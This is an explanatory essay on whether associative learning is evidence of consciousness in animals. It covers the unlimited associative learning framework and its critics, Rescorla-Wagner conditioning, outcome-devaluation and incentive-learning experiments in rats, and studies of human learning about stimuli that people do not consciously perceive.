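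The hallmarks have changed less. There were seven in 2016, when the self and the body shared an entry, and eight in 2020 and 2025. The additions to the UAL criteria aren't arbitrary, since the 2016 paper had already connected trace conditioning with the persistence of mental states over time. But they affect whether a species counts as having UAL. An animal that can do second-order conditioning with novel compounds but can't bridge a gap in time would meet the 2019 criteria and fail the 2020 ones.

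### Which animals, and since when

Birch and colleagues conjecture that most vertebrates, some arthropods (including honeybees and fruit flies) and the coleoid cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) have UAL and are therefore conscious. Experimenters have mostly tested for its features separately, so the claim that all these animals have UAL is an extrapolation.

If all or most living vertebrates have UAL, the simplest explanation is that they inherited it from an ancestor in the Cambrian period, which Jablonka and Ginsburg date to between about 540 and 485 million years ago. They say that fossil brains show the necessary structures in both early vertebrates and early arthropods. Coleoid cephalopods appear in the fossil record about 250 million years later. This suggests that consciousness evolved three times, in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods.

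Jablonka and Ginsburg also think UAL may have evolved only twice, if vertebrates and arthropods inherited it from a common ancestor. But that ancestor also gave rise to molluscs, so the mollusc line would have had to lose UAL before cephalopods evolved it again. Jablonka and Ginsburg do think some lineages lost UAL along with their brains.

Ginsburg and Jablonka add that associative learning helped drive the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the major animal groups appeared. Animals that learned could exploit new foods and places within one lifetime, and their predators, prey and competitors had to adapt. Learning could also cause a lot of stress, because an animal that flees from every partial sign of a predator will have many false alarms. Birch and colleagues suggest that this favoured the evolution of ways to limit stress and to forget. They concede that no experiment could test whether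 learning drove the explosion.

UAL is a positive marker of consciousness, so an animal that doesn't show it may still be conscious. Even an earthworm that fails every test may feel something. Newborn babies can't yet display UAL, which takes a store of memories, but Jablonka and Ginsburg consider them conscious because they have the kind of brain that evolved for UAL.

For the same reason, the Cambrian is only the latest date by which consciousness could have begun. Ginsburg and Jablonka don't always keep to this. In 2025 they described the world before UAL as one in which nothing could be felt or perceived. A positive marker doesn't support that description without the additional claim that nothing less than UAL was enough for consciousness.

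### Mental selection

The 2025 paper also proposes that consciousness changed how evolution works. Darwin distinguished natural selection from artificial selection by breeders. Jablonka and Ginsburg place "mental selection" between the two. In mental selection, conscious animals make choices based on what they perceive and feel, and those choices affect which other organisms survive and reproduce.

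The peacock's tail is the classic example, since its pattern could evolve only if peahens noticed differences between tails and preferred some to others. The male Australian peacock spider raises two brightly coloured flaps, waves a pair of legs and vibrates, and a female who rejects him may eat him. Predators can have a similar effect. Stick insects resemble twigs and leaves in fine detail because sharp-eyed predators ate the ones that didn't. The organism sending the signal need not be conscious. Some orchids, for example, look and smell like female bees because male bees visited the best imitations. Flowers pollinated only by wind, by contrast, are colourless and have no scent.

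Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest that elaborate signals are signs of consciousness and might even reveal conscious life on another planet. But the examples show only that the receivers could discriminate between signals. This shows they were conscious only if such discrimination requires unlimited associative learning (UAL) and UAL requires consciousness.

Unconscious sorting can produce some mimicry. A weed called false flax evolved seeds that travel about as far as flax seeds when winnowed, because farmers kept and resowed the weed seeds that landed with the crop. The farmers were conscious, but the moving air sorted the seeds. Defenders can reply that air sorts seeds by one or two properties, whereas a peahen compares whole patterns. Even so, the argument for her consciousness rests on unlimited associative learning (UAL), so the peacock's tail adds no independent evidence.

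### Romanes and Locke again

Romanes left open how much an animal had to learn to pass his test, whereas UAL specifies what it must be able to learn. The reasoning is also different. Romanes argued that inherited machinery couldn't explain learning, while Ginsburg and Jablonka ask what the inherited machinery for learning has to be like. Their argument has three steps:

1. The animal is capable of UAL.
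2. In an evolved animal, UAL requires machinery with all eight hallmarks.
3. A living animal with all eight hallmarks is conscious.

Biologists could establish the first two steps of this argument by studying behaviour and brains, without deciding whether the animal feels anything. To that extent, the argument doesn't depend on the doctrine, which Jaynes blamed on Locke, that learning is the association of ideas and that ideas are conscious.

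However, some of the hallmarks have two meanings, as "idea" did in the older argument. Bronfman and colleagues write that the features of a compound stimulus are "coherently and conjointly experienced". An animal that approaches the light and tone together but avoids each alone is responding to the combination differently than to either part, but this doesn't show that it experiences the combination as one thing. If "binding" means only the effect on behaviour, the second step is fairly safe, but the third needs an argument. Defining it as a unified experience makes the third step easy, but no learning experiment has established the second step in that sense.

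The 2007 version was more vulnerable to this problem because it defined the animal's inner evaluators as feelings. The later versions are better because they describe the mechanisms first.

### Does complex learning need feeling?

The neuroscientist Brian Key and the philosopher Deborah Brown doubt that learning reveals feeling even in the octopus, which is among the most impressive learners of any invertebrate. Their paper *Designing Brains for Pain* (2018) re-examines older experiments in which blinded octopuses learned by touch to accept one object and reject another with a different texture. The octopuses received a piece of sardine for accepting the right object and a mild electric shock for accepting the wrong one.

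Octopuses that had lost the whole upper part of the brain could not learn to reject the wrong object. Those that kept one region of it, the inferior frontal system, could learn to do so, although they could no longer walk or swim. Octopuses that had lost only that region moved normally but failed to reject the object. When shocked, they swam quickly away while still gripping it. Key and Brown conclude that whatever an octopus feels when shocked does not drive its learning, and that avoidance learning is therefore no evidence of pain.

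This conclusion goes too far. The octopus that fled with the object reacted to the shock without learning from it, but only an octopus that learned without pain would support the conclusion. Some sedatives prevent patients from forming memories, so a patient might wince during a procedure and learn nothing from it. That would not show that pain plays no part in ordinary learning.

Key and Brown have a better argument from the octopuses that kept only the inferior frontal system. If these octopuses needed pain to learn, it must have arisen in that system, but its wiring resembles that of the human hippocampus, which handles memory and doesn't generate pain. Learning to avoid things by sight depends on other lobes, so pain would have to arise separately in those as well. Key and Brown find this unlikely, though someone who thinks an octopus's pain could be organised very differently from ours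 might not.

Rejecting one texture is far too simple to count as UAL, so Ginsburg and Jablonka could accept all of this and still say the octopus's more complex learning is evidence of experience. The larger disagreement is about what experience requires. Key and Brown think a brain can feel pain only if one of its networks models what another is doing and predicts what it will do next. They argue that the octopus brain has no such network.

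Higher-order theorists hold that an animal with all eight hallmarks would still feel nothing unless its brain also represented its own mental states. Birch and colleagues accept that their framework is incompatible with this view, but reply that higher-order theorists have no convincing evidence that such representation is needed and find it hard to explain why it should be.

That may be right, but one could ask for the same kind of evidence that the eight hallmarks are enough. The framework relies here on agreement among researchers, though higher-order theory is one of the main theories in the field, and LeDoux, for one, rejects the third step of the argument. The agreement is more accurately described as a majority than a consensus.

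The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey would say that unlimited associative learning (UAL) marks only "cognitive consciousness", an intelligent use of shared information that may involve no feeling. He looks for signs of feeling such as imaginative play and understanding what others feel, and finds them only in some birds and mammals. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that UAL already involves the sense of self that Humphrey considers central, and that his more elaborate version of it evolved later. But Humphrey could accept that an animal with UAL distinguishes itself from the world and still deny that doing so feels like anything to the animal.

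The philosopher Walter Veit and the neuroscientist Louis Irwin think UAL is too demanding. They think feelings that evaluate things, together with some sense of self, are enough for consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that such evaluation would require all of UAL's machinery. This again treats the machinery as necessary for consciousness, but UAL can be a positive marker even if it isn't. Jablonka and Ginsburg could have said that Veit and Irwin may be right about simpler animals.

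### What evolution can and cannot prove

Veit is also the main target of a criticism of evolutionary theories in general. He argues that animals in the Cambrian faced much harder choices between competing actions, and that feelings evolved as a common currency for making them. In *How to Live in the Moment*, de Weerd and Dung (2025) call this approach "evolution-first" because it uses evolutionary reasoning as an independent foundation for claims about what consciousness is and which animals have it. They object that fossils can't provide this foundation. We can infer something about consciousness from a fossil braincase only if we already know how brains of that kind relate to consciousness, and we can learn this only from living animals and people.

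De Weerd and Dung explicitly say that the UAL framework is not evolution-first, so the criticism does not apply to it, even though Jablonka and Ginsburg call their theory evolution-centred. The marker depends on theories of consciousness, which researchers test on living subjects, and the evolutionary history follows from the marker.

This answers the charge against the framework but limits what its history can prove. Someone who uses UAL to date the origin of consciousness to the Cambrian can't then cite that date as evidence for UAL. De Weerd and Dung call such reasoning viciously circular. Using mental selection to support the marker would be equally circular.

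### Conjectures and predictions

Birch raised a more practical worry in his review of the 2019 book. He imagined a critic calling the project "conjectures on conjectures on conjectures", and had some sympathy with the complaint. No one had shown that UAL requires consciousness even in humans, and no one had tested any animal for the full set of abilities that make up UAL. Ginsburg and Jablonka had counted other abilities, such as navigation and learning about number, as proxies for it. Yet they used UAL to decide which animals are conscious, and then used those judgments to date the origin of consciousness.

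Some invented figures show how quickly the uncertainty grows. If there is a 70% chance that UAL is a sound marker and, independently, a 70% chance that bees have it, the chance that both are true is 49%. If the evolutionary story has a 70% chance of being right given the other two, the chance of all three is about 34%. The 49% is the probability that this argument about bees is sound, not the probability that bees are conscious, because they might be conscious even if UAL is a bad marker.

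Birch defended the book as the start of a research programme. He thought the history of associative learning would still be valuable even if the link with consciousness failed. He then joined Ginsburg and Jablonka in setting out eleven testable predictions, which the table lists in plainer terms.

| Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The five features belong together | As an animal develops, acquiring one feature helps it acquire others |
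| | A species that has one feature is more likely to have the rest |
| | Brain damage that impairs one feature also impairs others, but may spare simpler learning |
| UAL marks consciousness | When people don't consciously perceive a stimulus, they can't do UAL with it, though simpler learning may survive |
| | People with blindsight can't do UAL with things shown in their blind area |
| | Whatever brain activity accompanies conscious perception also accompanies UAL |
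| Vertebrates, arthropods and coleoid cephalopods have UAL | These animals pass tests of its features, and of related abilities such as weighing one motive against another |
| | Conditions that stop people from consciously seeing a stimulus make these animals fail the same tests, but not simpler ones |
| UAL had costs | The gene networks behind associative learning changed together with those behind the stress response |
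| | Animals with UAL pass fewer effects of stress on to their offspring |
| | The gene networks behind learning also changed together with those behind active forgetting |

People with blindsight, which is caused by brain damage, say they see nothing in part of their field of vision but can still respond to some things there. In people without such damage, experimenters can keep a picture out of awareness by masking it, which means showing it very briefly and following it with another image. Jablonka and Ginsburg repeated these predictions in 2025 and added that characteristic activity should appear in the brain regions that carry out UAL as people and animals wake from anaesthesia.

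The predictions about masking and blindsight are the most important, because the five features could cluster perfectly and evolve exactly as predicted in animals that felt nothing. Only people can report what they perceived, so only experiments on people can directly compare UAL with awareness. When Birch wrote his review, psychologists had reported unconscious learning about stimuli that were both novel and compound, but he knew of no experiment that had found second-order conditioning with subliminal stimuli, and none that had looked for it and failed to find it.

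If people could do UAL with a stimulus they didn't consciously perceive, this would remove the main reason for linking UAL with experience, since under the framework the two should be present or absent together. Birch notes that consciousness might still make such learning faster or more reliable. Researchers would then have to look for a difference in how well an animal learns, which is harder to use as a marker than whether it can do UAL at all.

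The prediction might hold in people but fail in bees, so the framework also predicts that masking will stop animals from doing UAL while leaving simpler learning intact. Gutfreund would presumably object, as he did to the monkey experiment, that a positive result would show only that bees respond as people do. But the prediction could easily be false, and a theory that bees feel nothing gives no particular reason to expect it to be true.

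## What an animal links together when it learns

When a hungry rat presses a lever and a food pellet drops into a tray, the rat soon presses more often. It may have learned that pressing brings pellets, or the sight of the lever may simply have come to trigger a press, much as a tap below the knee triggers a kick. The difference matters for the older argument for the learning test, which says that an animal that learns is associating ideas. Locke used "idea" to mean whatever occupies a mind when it thinks. If the rat has only gained a new reflex, nothing in it stands for the pellet, so it has no idea of a pellet to associate with anything.

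### From stimulus to response

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that rats learned by acquiring reflexes. *Place vs. Response Learning* names Thorndike, Edwin Guthrie, Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence as leading defenders of this stimulus-response view. On this view, a stimulus, such as the sight of a junction in a maze, becomes linked to a movement, such as a left turn. Food at the end of the maze strengthens the link but isn't part of it. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, explains that this makes the consequences of the rat's behaviour irrelevant to the rat. It turns left because food followed its earlier left turns, not because it is trying to get somewhere.

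Hull gave the fullest version. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes his theory that hunger, thirst and other needs all feed one general drive, and that a reduction in that drive strengthens the link that produced it. Some early results fitted this surprisingly well. Rats that had learned a response when hungry kept making it when thirsty, or even after mild shocks. But the effect was limited, which suggests that a rat's needs are less interchangeable than Hull thought.

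Priestley left the vibrations out of Hartley's theory but kept the ideas. Hull, who wanted psychology to do without introspection, left out the ideas as well but kept the associations. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* notes that he still shared the older associationists' assumption that simple bonds studied in isolation would eventually explain complex behaviour.

The main rival view was that animals learn how events are related and form expectations about them. On this view, learning links two representations. A representation is an inner state that stands for something, such as food, and that the animal can use even when that thing is absent.

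### A rule for the strength of an association

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how much an animal learns each time one stimulus accompanies another in Pavlovian conditioning:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a conditioned stimulus, such as a tone, and an unconditioned stimulus, such as food. ΔV is the change in that strength on one trial. α depends on how noticeable the tone is, β depends on the food, and their product is the learning rate. λ is the greatest strength the food can support, and it is zero on a trial without food. ΣV is the combined strength of all the conditioned stimuli present, so if there is only a tone, it equals the tone's V.

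Suppose that the learning rate is 0.3, the maximum is 1 and the tone starts with no strength at all. Three pairings of the tone with food then give these values:

| Trial | Strength before | Gap to the maximum | Gain (0.3 × gap) | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.657 |

Each pairing closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the animal learns quickly at first and then more slowly. If the experimenter sounds the tone without food, the gap becomes 0 − 0.657, and the strength falls by 30% of 0.657, or about 0.197, to 0.46.

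The sum in the rule explains a finding called blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new stimulus if an old one already predicts the food. Suppose a light comes on with the tone after the third pairing. The gap is only 0.343, so the light gains about 0.10 on its first trial. An equally noticeable light would have gained 0.30 by itself.

Psychologists often call the gap "surprise", but the rule doesn't require the animal to be surprised. It needs only a quantity that rises and falls by the right amounts. That quantity could be how readily one nerve cell excites another, so an association can be a connection that changes in strength without involving any idea. *Structure Learning in a Sensorimotor Association Task* points out that the rule is a form of the delta rule, which engineers use to train simple neural networks.

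However, the rule doesn't specify what the association joins. V might be the strength of a link from the tone either to salivation or to a representation of food. The learning curve could look the same either way. To tell these apart, experimenters have to change something after the animal has learned and see how the animal responds.

### Linking two neutral events

In 1939 the psychologist W. J. Brogden repeatedly gave dogs a bell and a light together, with no food or shock. He then paired one of the two with a shock to the paw until the dogs lifted the leg when that stimulus came without the shock. They often lifted the leg at the other stimulus too, though it had never been paired with a shock. Dogs that had not been given the bell and light together responded this way much less often.

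This is called sensory preconditioning. It resembles second-order conditioning, but the order of training is reversed, which makes it harder to explain on the stimulus-response view. When the dogs first heard the bell and saw the light together, they weren't yet lifting their legs, and there was no reward or punishment to strengthen a link with any movement. The natural explanation is that they linked the bell with the light.

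A stimulus-response theorist could reply that the dogs pricked up their ears at the bell. The light might then have become linked to pricking up the ears, and the sensation of doing that might later have become linked to lifting the leg. This explanation is possible, but it assumes a movement that nobody measured. Burton and Balleine take sensory preconditioning to show that animals can associate events whether or not those events matter to them, although they leave open whether an animal's needs influence this kind of learning.

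### Spoiling the reward

Outcome devaluation tests more directly whether a rat's lever pressing depends on a representation of food. The experimenter makes the food unattractive while the lever is out of reach, then checks whether the rat still presses it. The test is related to the ability to revise values quickly, one of the features of unlimited associative learning.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, so that half developed an aversion to the food they had worked for and half to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

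During this test, pressing the lever produced no food, a procedure psychologists call a test in extinction. If it had, the rats could have discovered that pressing now delivered something nasty, and this punishment could have weakened a simple link between lever and press. The comparison with rats that had an aversion to the free food shows that illness hadn't just made rats less active. Later sessions confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

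This result is hard to explain on the stimulus-response view. The rats became ill away from the lever, so nothing weakened the link between seeing the lever and pressing it. They must have retained information about which food the lever produced and combined it with what they later learned about that food.

Peter Holland found similar effects in Pavlovian conditioning. After rats had learned that a sound meant food, he made the food unattractive without playing the sound, and the rats then responded less to the sound. In another experiment, he taught rats that a tone meant food, then played the tone without food and made them ill. They later ate less of the food. The illness could have affected their appetite for that food only if the tone had activated a representation of it.

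Animals don't always learn to expect a specific reward. Burton and Balleine describe an experiment in which rats learned that one stimulus signaled water, then received food after that stimulus and a new one were presented together. The old stimulus partly blocked learning about the new one, even though it had signaled water, not food. The rats seem to have learned something more general, roughly that something good was coming.

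Some learned responses don't depend on the value of the reward, either. Holland and Rescorla reported in 1975 that devaluing food did not reduce second-order conditioned responses. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) mentions one explanation, that such a response doesn't depend on the stimulus's relation to the food. This weakens the case for treating second-order conditioning as evidence of rich representation, because an animal could build one association on another without the second including any representation of the final reward.

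### Goals and habits

A rat can press the same lever for different reasons at different times. Adams (1982) found that rats pressed less after the food was devalued if they had earned it only 100 times during training. Rats that had earned it 500 times pressed about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued, because pressing the lever had become a habit with long practice.

The training schedule also affects how readily rats form habits. If pressing faster brings more food, rats tend to stay sensitive to what the food is worth. Habits form more readily when food becomes available only after a certain time, so that extra presses gain little.

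Burton and Balleine explain habits much as Hull explained all learning, as links between stimuli and responses, strengthened by reward. By contrast, *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* quotes Dickinson's 2016 definition of a goal-directed action, which requires the animal to represent both the causal relation between the action and its outcome and the outcome's current value. These work roughly like a belief and a desire. The rat "believes" that pressing a lever produces pellets and "wants" pellets, so it presses.

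Even so, goal-directed action need not involve anything beyond association. de Wit and Dickinson (2009), in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, argue that associations can play the role of beliefs and desires. For instance, the thought of a goal may call to mind the action that obtained it before. This is Hume's kind of association, between things represented, though using the word "thought" doesn't settle whether the rat is conscious of anything.

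Outcome devaluation is better evidence than learning alone that an animal represents a goal. A goal-directed lever press and a habitual one can look almost identical, so watching a well-trained animal work for food doesn't reveal which it is doing. According to Burton and Balleine, there is considerable evidence that rodents, primates and some birds represent the outcomes of their actions, but far more kinds of animals can learn.

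### Tasting the food again

Dickinson and Bernard Balleine went further and argued that goal-directed action requires feelings. Adams and Dickinson had paired food with illness several times, so their rats had tasted the food again after it first made them ill. Dickinson and Balleine began by asking how devaluation would affect rats that hadn't tasted the food again.

Balleine and colleagues summarise experiments published in 1991 in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session. Immediately after the session, some rats received an injection that made them ill, while others received it after a delay. The rats that became ill straight away pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sugar again beforehand. If a rat learns that sugar predicts illness, one immediate pairing should have been enough to reduce pressing without the second taste.

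Similarly, a person who eats prawns and is sick that night might eagerly order them again the next week, only to find them disgusting at the first mouthful. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* says that the idea was originally based on some misadventures with food in Italy.

Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning, and it also occurs with hunger. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. When he later made some of them hungry, they pressed no more than the others. Rats that had previously eaten the food while hungry did change how much they pressed. Hunger alone doesn't seem to make a rat value a particular food more. Burton and Balleine report similar findings for thirst, warmth and sex.

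Rescorla found conflicting evidence. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after giving them one of the rewards. The rats then performed the action that had produced that reward less often, even though they hadn't tasted it since becoming ill.

Balleine and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how close an action is to the reward. In their earlier experiments, rats had to press a lever and then push open a panel to reach the sugar, but Rescorla's rats did not have to push a panel. So the researchers trained rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. In one experiment, eight rats became ill right after earning sugar and eight others six hours later. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed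 the first just as much.

In another experiment, all sixteen rats became ill immediately. Half then drank the sugar solution again and half drank water. In the test, the rats that had tasted the sugar again performed the first action less often than those that had drunk water. The second action was already infrequent in both groups.

One explanation is that the sight of the lever or chain used last acts as a Pavlovian signal for sugar and adds to the rat's motivation, and that illness weakens this effect at once. Tasting would then matter only for actions further from the reward. Balleine and colleagues also consider a simpler account, in which the rat associates the last action with the sugar's most noticeable features and the first action with fainter ones. Illness would devalue the noticeable features first, and tasting would bring the two sets together and devalue the rest. If so, the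 retasting result wouldn't require a separate system for learning values.

An animal's nervous system can sometimes update the value of a signal without a new taste. *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* discusses an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge in which rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. When the researchers then gave them a strong need for salt for the first time, the rats went eagerly to the lever before tasting the salt again. This was a Pavlovian response to a signal rather than an action performed to get salt, so it is compatible with incentive learning.

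### Does the value have to be felt?

Dickinson and Balleine think that incentive learning reveals what feelings are for. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. A goal-directed action depends on how much value the animal assigns to its outcome.
2. For many actions, hunger or illness doesn't change that value until the animal has contact with the outcome again.
3. Contact changes the value by giving the animal a pleasant or unpleasant experience.
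4. So an animal that learns the value of its goals in this way has experiences.

In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) call this the hedonic interface theory. One system in the animal regulates bodily needs, and another chooses actions by representing their outcomes. Feeling passes information about value from the first to the second. The resulting representation of value can itself be free of feeling, so the theory doesn't imply that a rat enjoys anything while it is pressing. Jablonka and Ginsburg draw on the theory when they say that unlimited associative learning involves representations that guide goal-directed behaviour.

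This argument is better than inferring feeling directly from learning, because it gives feeling a specific function. Dickinson and Balleine say that a chick or a rat learns what an outcome is worth through feeling, whereas Morgan couldn't say what a feeling added to the connections in his chick's brain.

The objection is that step 3 doesn't follow from the experiments. Rats must taste the sugar again after an illness before they lower its stored value, but the signal that lowers it could be unconscious. A shop's computer can show a similar delay without having to feel the price. If it records prices only when deliveries arrive and the wholesaler raises a price on Monday, its record stays out of date until the next delivery.

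Other researchers think the relevant processes are unconscious. Anselme (2016) argues that "wanting" and "liking", the basic brain processes that guide animals towards rewards, operate unconsciously. This would help to explain why people with addictions often can't control their urges by conscious effort. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) cites Dickinson and Balleine for the idea that pleasure connects sensation with goal-directed action, but defines pleasure as a "liking" reaction whether or not anyone consciously feels it, so pleasure could make this connection without being conscious.

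Some human evidence supports this. In an experiment by Piotr Winkielman and Berridge, thirsty people drank more of a fruit drink after subliminal pictures of happy faces than after angry ones, but didn't report feeling any different. *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions* objects that critics who cite such studies confuse emotion with the processing of value, because an emotion is by definition something we feel. But if emotions must be felt, the experiments with rats show only that rats process value, and we still need a reason to think that they have emotions. "Emotion" is ambiguous here in the same way as "idea" was in the Lockean argument.

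*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes another study, which tested people who had already eaten their fill. Subliminal pictures of the pizza or pie they could win still changed their responses selectively. However, these people were following instructions and had presumably enjoyed both foods before. None of them learned a new action for a reward they couldn't consciously feel. Such learning would be a much harder test for Dickinson and Balleine's theory.

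The best human evidence on the other side comes from pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage. Moncoucy and colleagues report that people with this condition can tell where an injury is but don't mind it, and don't act to protect themselves even when it could do lasting harm. This suggests that sensing damage isn't enough to motivate someone to avoid it, and that the unpleasantness of pain affects behavior. But the brain damage might disrupt both the feeling and an unconscious value signal that normally accompanies it. We would then see the same indifference even if the unconscious signal alone normally motivates people to protect themselves.

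Moncoucy and colleagues concede that an unconscious system could in principle signal value, but they regard this as a merely logical possibility, which would require animals to have evolved differently or to be philosophers' zombies. They may be right, but the argument was supposed to establish, among other things, that value signals in rats evolved as feelings. Assuming this makes the argument much less useful as evidence.

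Devaluation experiments are much better evidence than learning alone that some animals link representations of absent things, but they do not show whether those representations are conscious. A defender of the Lockean argument therefore needs the further premise that representations of this kind, or the values attached to them, must be conscious.

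## What people learn about things they do not consciously perceive

A rat's lever pressing can show that it represents a pellet, but the rat can't report whether it experiences anything when it does so. People can report their experiences, so much of the argument about animals depends on experiments with people. If people learn what a signal predicts even when they don't consciously perceive it, then learning of that kind doesn't require experience of the signal, at least in humans. If they consistently fail to learn about such signals, this kind of learning becomes better evidence of experience.

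### Hiding a stimulus

A masked symbol may appear for only a twentieth of a second, and most people report seeing only the pattern shown before or after it. In continuous flash suppression, one eye looks at a picture while the other looks at a bright, rapidly changing pattern, and the person may see only the pattern for several seconds.

These methods don't always hide the stimulus from everyone, so experimenters also have to check what each person perceived. *In the Blink of an Eye* (Åsli and Flaten, 2012) describes two criteria. People are unaware of a stimulus by the subjective criterion if they report not having perceived it. They are unaware by the objective criterion if they do no better than chance in a forced-choice task, where they must give an answer such as "left" or "right" even when they feel they are guessing.

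People do not always report what they experience. Someone who glimpses a curved line may say they saw nothing because they are unsure or have forgotten it by the end of the session. People may also fail to report what they have learned about which signal predicts an outcome. *Fear learning and generalization in youth with early-stage transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms* describes young people who seemed not to know which signal came with something unpleasant, yet responded somewhat differently to the threatening signal and the safe one. They may have learned without awareness, or known more than they could put into words.

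Forced choice can mislead in both directions. People with blindsight can answer correctly about things they say they don't see, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee experience. On the other hand, a short test may fail to detect a little awareness. In the experiment reported in *Subliminally and Supraliminally Acquired Long-Term Memories Jointly Bias Delayed Decisions*, people averaged 50.17% on a test of hidden faces and 49.11% on a test of hidden occupations, where guessing would give 50%. Even these scores don't prove that nobody saw anything, because the test might have been too insensitive. The researchers therefore also calculated a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio like the one for traits and consciousness:

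probability of the result if the effect exists ÷ probability of the result if it does not

By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 supports the effect, one below 1/3 counts against it, and anything in between is inconclusive. Researchers have to specify how large an effect they expect in order to calculate a Bayes factor.

Experimenters often drop people who do well on the awareness test and analyse the rest. This helps, but some people who saw a little will score badly by chance and stay in the analysis.

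### Plural nouns and thumb twitches

In Joel Greenspoon's 1955 experiment, one of the studies Jaynes relied on, a listener's approval led people to say more plural nouns. Greenspoon left out the few who could state the rule. But a person can have a wrong idea of the rule that still produces the right words. Later experimenters who questioned people more closely found that some had decided the listener wanted them to stay on one topic. Someone who lists jewels for this reason will say "rubies", "emeralds" and "diamonds", which are all plurals. They know why they are choosing these words, but they won't mention plurals when asked about the rule.

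The thumb-twitch experiment that Ralph Hefferline and his colleagues published in 1959 is harder to explain this way. The experimenters told some participants only that the study was about how noise affects bodily tension, so they had no reason to look for a way to stop the noise. They may have noticed some larger movement that happened to include the twitch, such as tensing an arm, but this is speculation.

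The psychologist William Brewer reviewed this literature in 1974 and concluded that there was no convincing evidence of conditioning in adult humans. He accepted that people start to sweat at a tone that comes before a shock, but argued that they sweat because they consciously expect the shock. One reason to think so is that people often stop sweating at the tone almost as soon as an experimenter tells them there will be no more shocks. Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, the association should weaken only gradually, over a series of tones without shocks.

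Jaynes's example of blinking at a light has also become doubtful. *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* describes an experiment that made it harder for 166 people to notice that a signal came before a puff of air. Those who noticed were much more likely to blink at the signal. Knowing the relation probably contributes to learned blinking, because explaining it to people can also greatly increase their learned blinking. Without that further evidence, the experiment's result might mean only that blinking helped people notice the relation.

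If Brewer was right, Jaynes was wrong to say that people learn just as well without being conscious of what they are learning. This supports Romanes's position less than it might seem to, because Brewer's claim was about adult humans. Perhaps people, who almost inevitably form theories about an experiment, learn through conscious expectations, while a snail learns by a simpler process that adults seldom rely on alone.

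### Fear of hidden pictures

Brewer focused mostly on awareness of the relation between events. Experimenters can test learning more strictly by hiding the signal itself, because people can hardly form a conscious theory about a picture they weren't aware of seeing.

Åsli and Flaten describe experiments by Arne Öhman and his colleagues in which people learned to associate pictures with something unpleasant. Masked pictures of snakes, spiders or angry faces could then make people sweat slightly, but masked pictures of flowers or mushrooms could not. This suggested that humans inherit a readiness to fear certain things, which works even without awareness. In 2014, Ottmar Lipp and his colleagues challenged this by obtaining fear conditioning not only with hidden pictures of snakes but also with hidden pictures of wallabies, which humans probably did not evolve to fear.

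Candace Raio and her colleagues reported in 2012 that people quickly learn to fear faces they do not consciously see, but soon lose the fear. *Rapid Unconscious Acquisition of Conditioned Fear with Low-Spatial-Frequency but Emotionally Neutral Stimuli* describes a similar pattern with blurred, emotionally neutral pictures. People acquired the fear within a few trials and lost it soon after the unpleasant event stopped. They learned more slowly when they could consciously see the pictures.

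If these results are sound, simple fear conditioning in an animal is poor evidence that the animal experiences the signal. That conclusion would fit the views of Jaynes and of Ginsburg and Jablonka, who since 2016 have not counted simple conditioning as evidence of consciousness. It would be a problem mainly for followers of Romanes, though they could still point out that everyone in these experiments was conscious and felt the shock.

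But these results may not be sound. Peter Lovibond and David Shanks reviewed the evidence in 2002 and, according to Åsli and Flaten, concluded that almost every study had measured awareness inadequately or used a procedure likely to underestimate it. Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 meta-analysis of many experiments. Most of the experiments had methodological weaknesses, and the better ones were less likely to report fear conditioning without awareness of the relation. There were also signs that researchers had published successes more readily than failures.

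One of those weaknesses is the order of the trials. Suppose an experimenter avoids giving more than two trials of the same kind in a row. After two safe pictures, the next must be the one paired with a shock. People who notice only that a shock seems due will sweat more on that trial, even though they can't tell the pictures apart. Over a few trials, this can look like rapid learning.

Whether people appear to learn without awareness also depends on how learning is measured. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination*, used pictures that were hard to tell apart, one of which predicted an unpleasant event. Sixteen people worked out which one, and eighteen didn't. Only the first group sweated more at the threatening picture, but the startle reflex showed learning without this knowledge. This reflex includes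 a blink at a sudden noise, and the blink is stronger when a person is afraid. People may have two learning systems, only one of which depends on awareness. Or one measure may just be more sensitive than the other to the same learning, as *Interoceptive fear learning to mild breathlessness as a laboratory model* warns about a similar result.

Åsli and Flaten timed the learned response to avoid having to measure awareness. In delay conditioning, the signal strengthened people's startle within 30 to 100 milliseconds of its onset, which was too soon for deliberate thought. This is good evidence that people can produce the learned response without thinking about it, but it does not show that they could have learned it without awareness. An experienced driver also brakes without thinking, but may have needed conscious practice to learn to do so.

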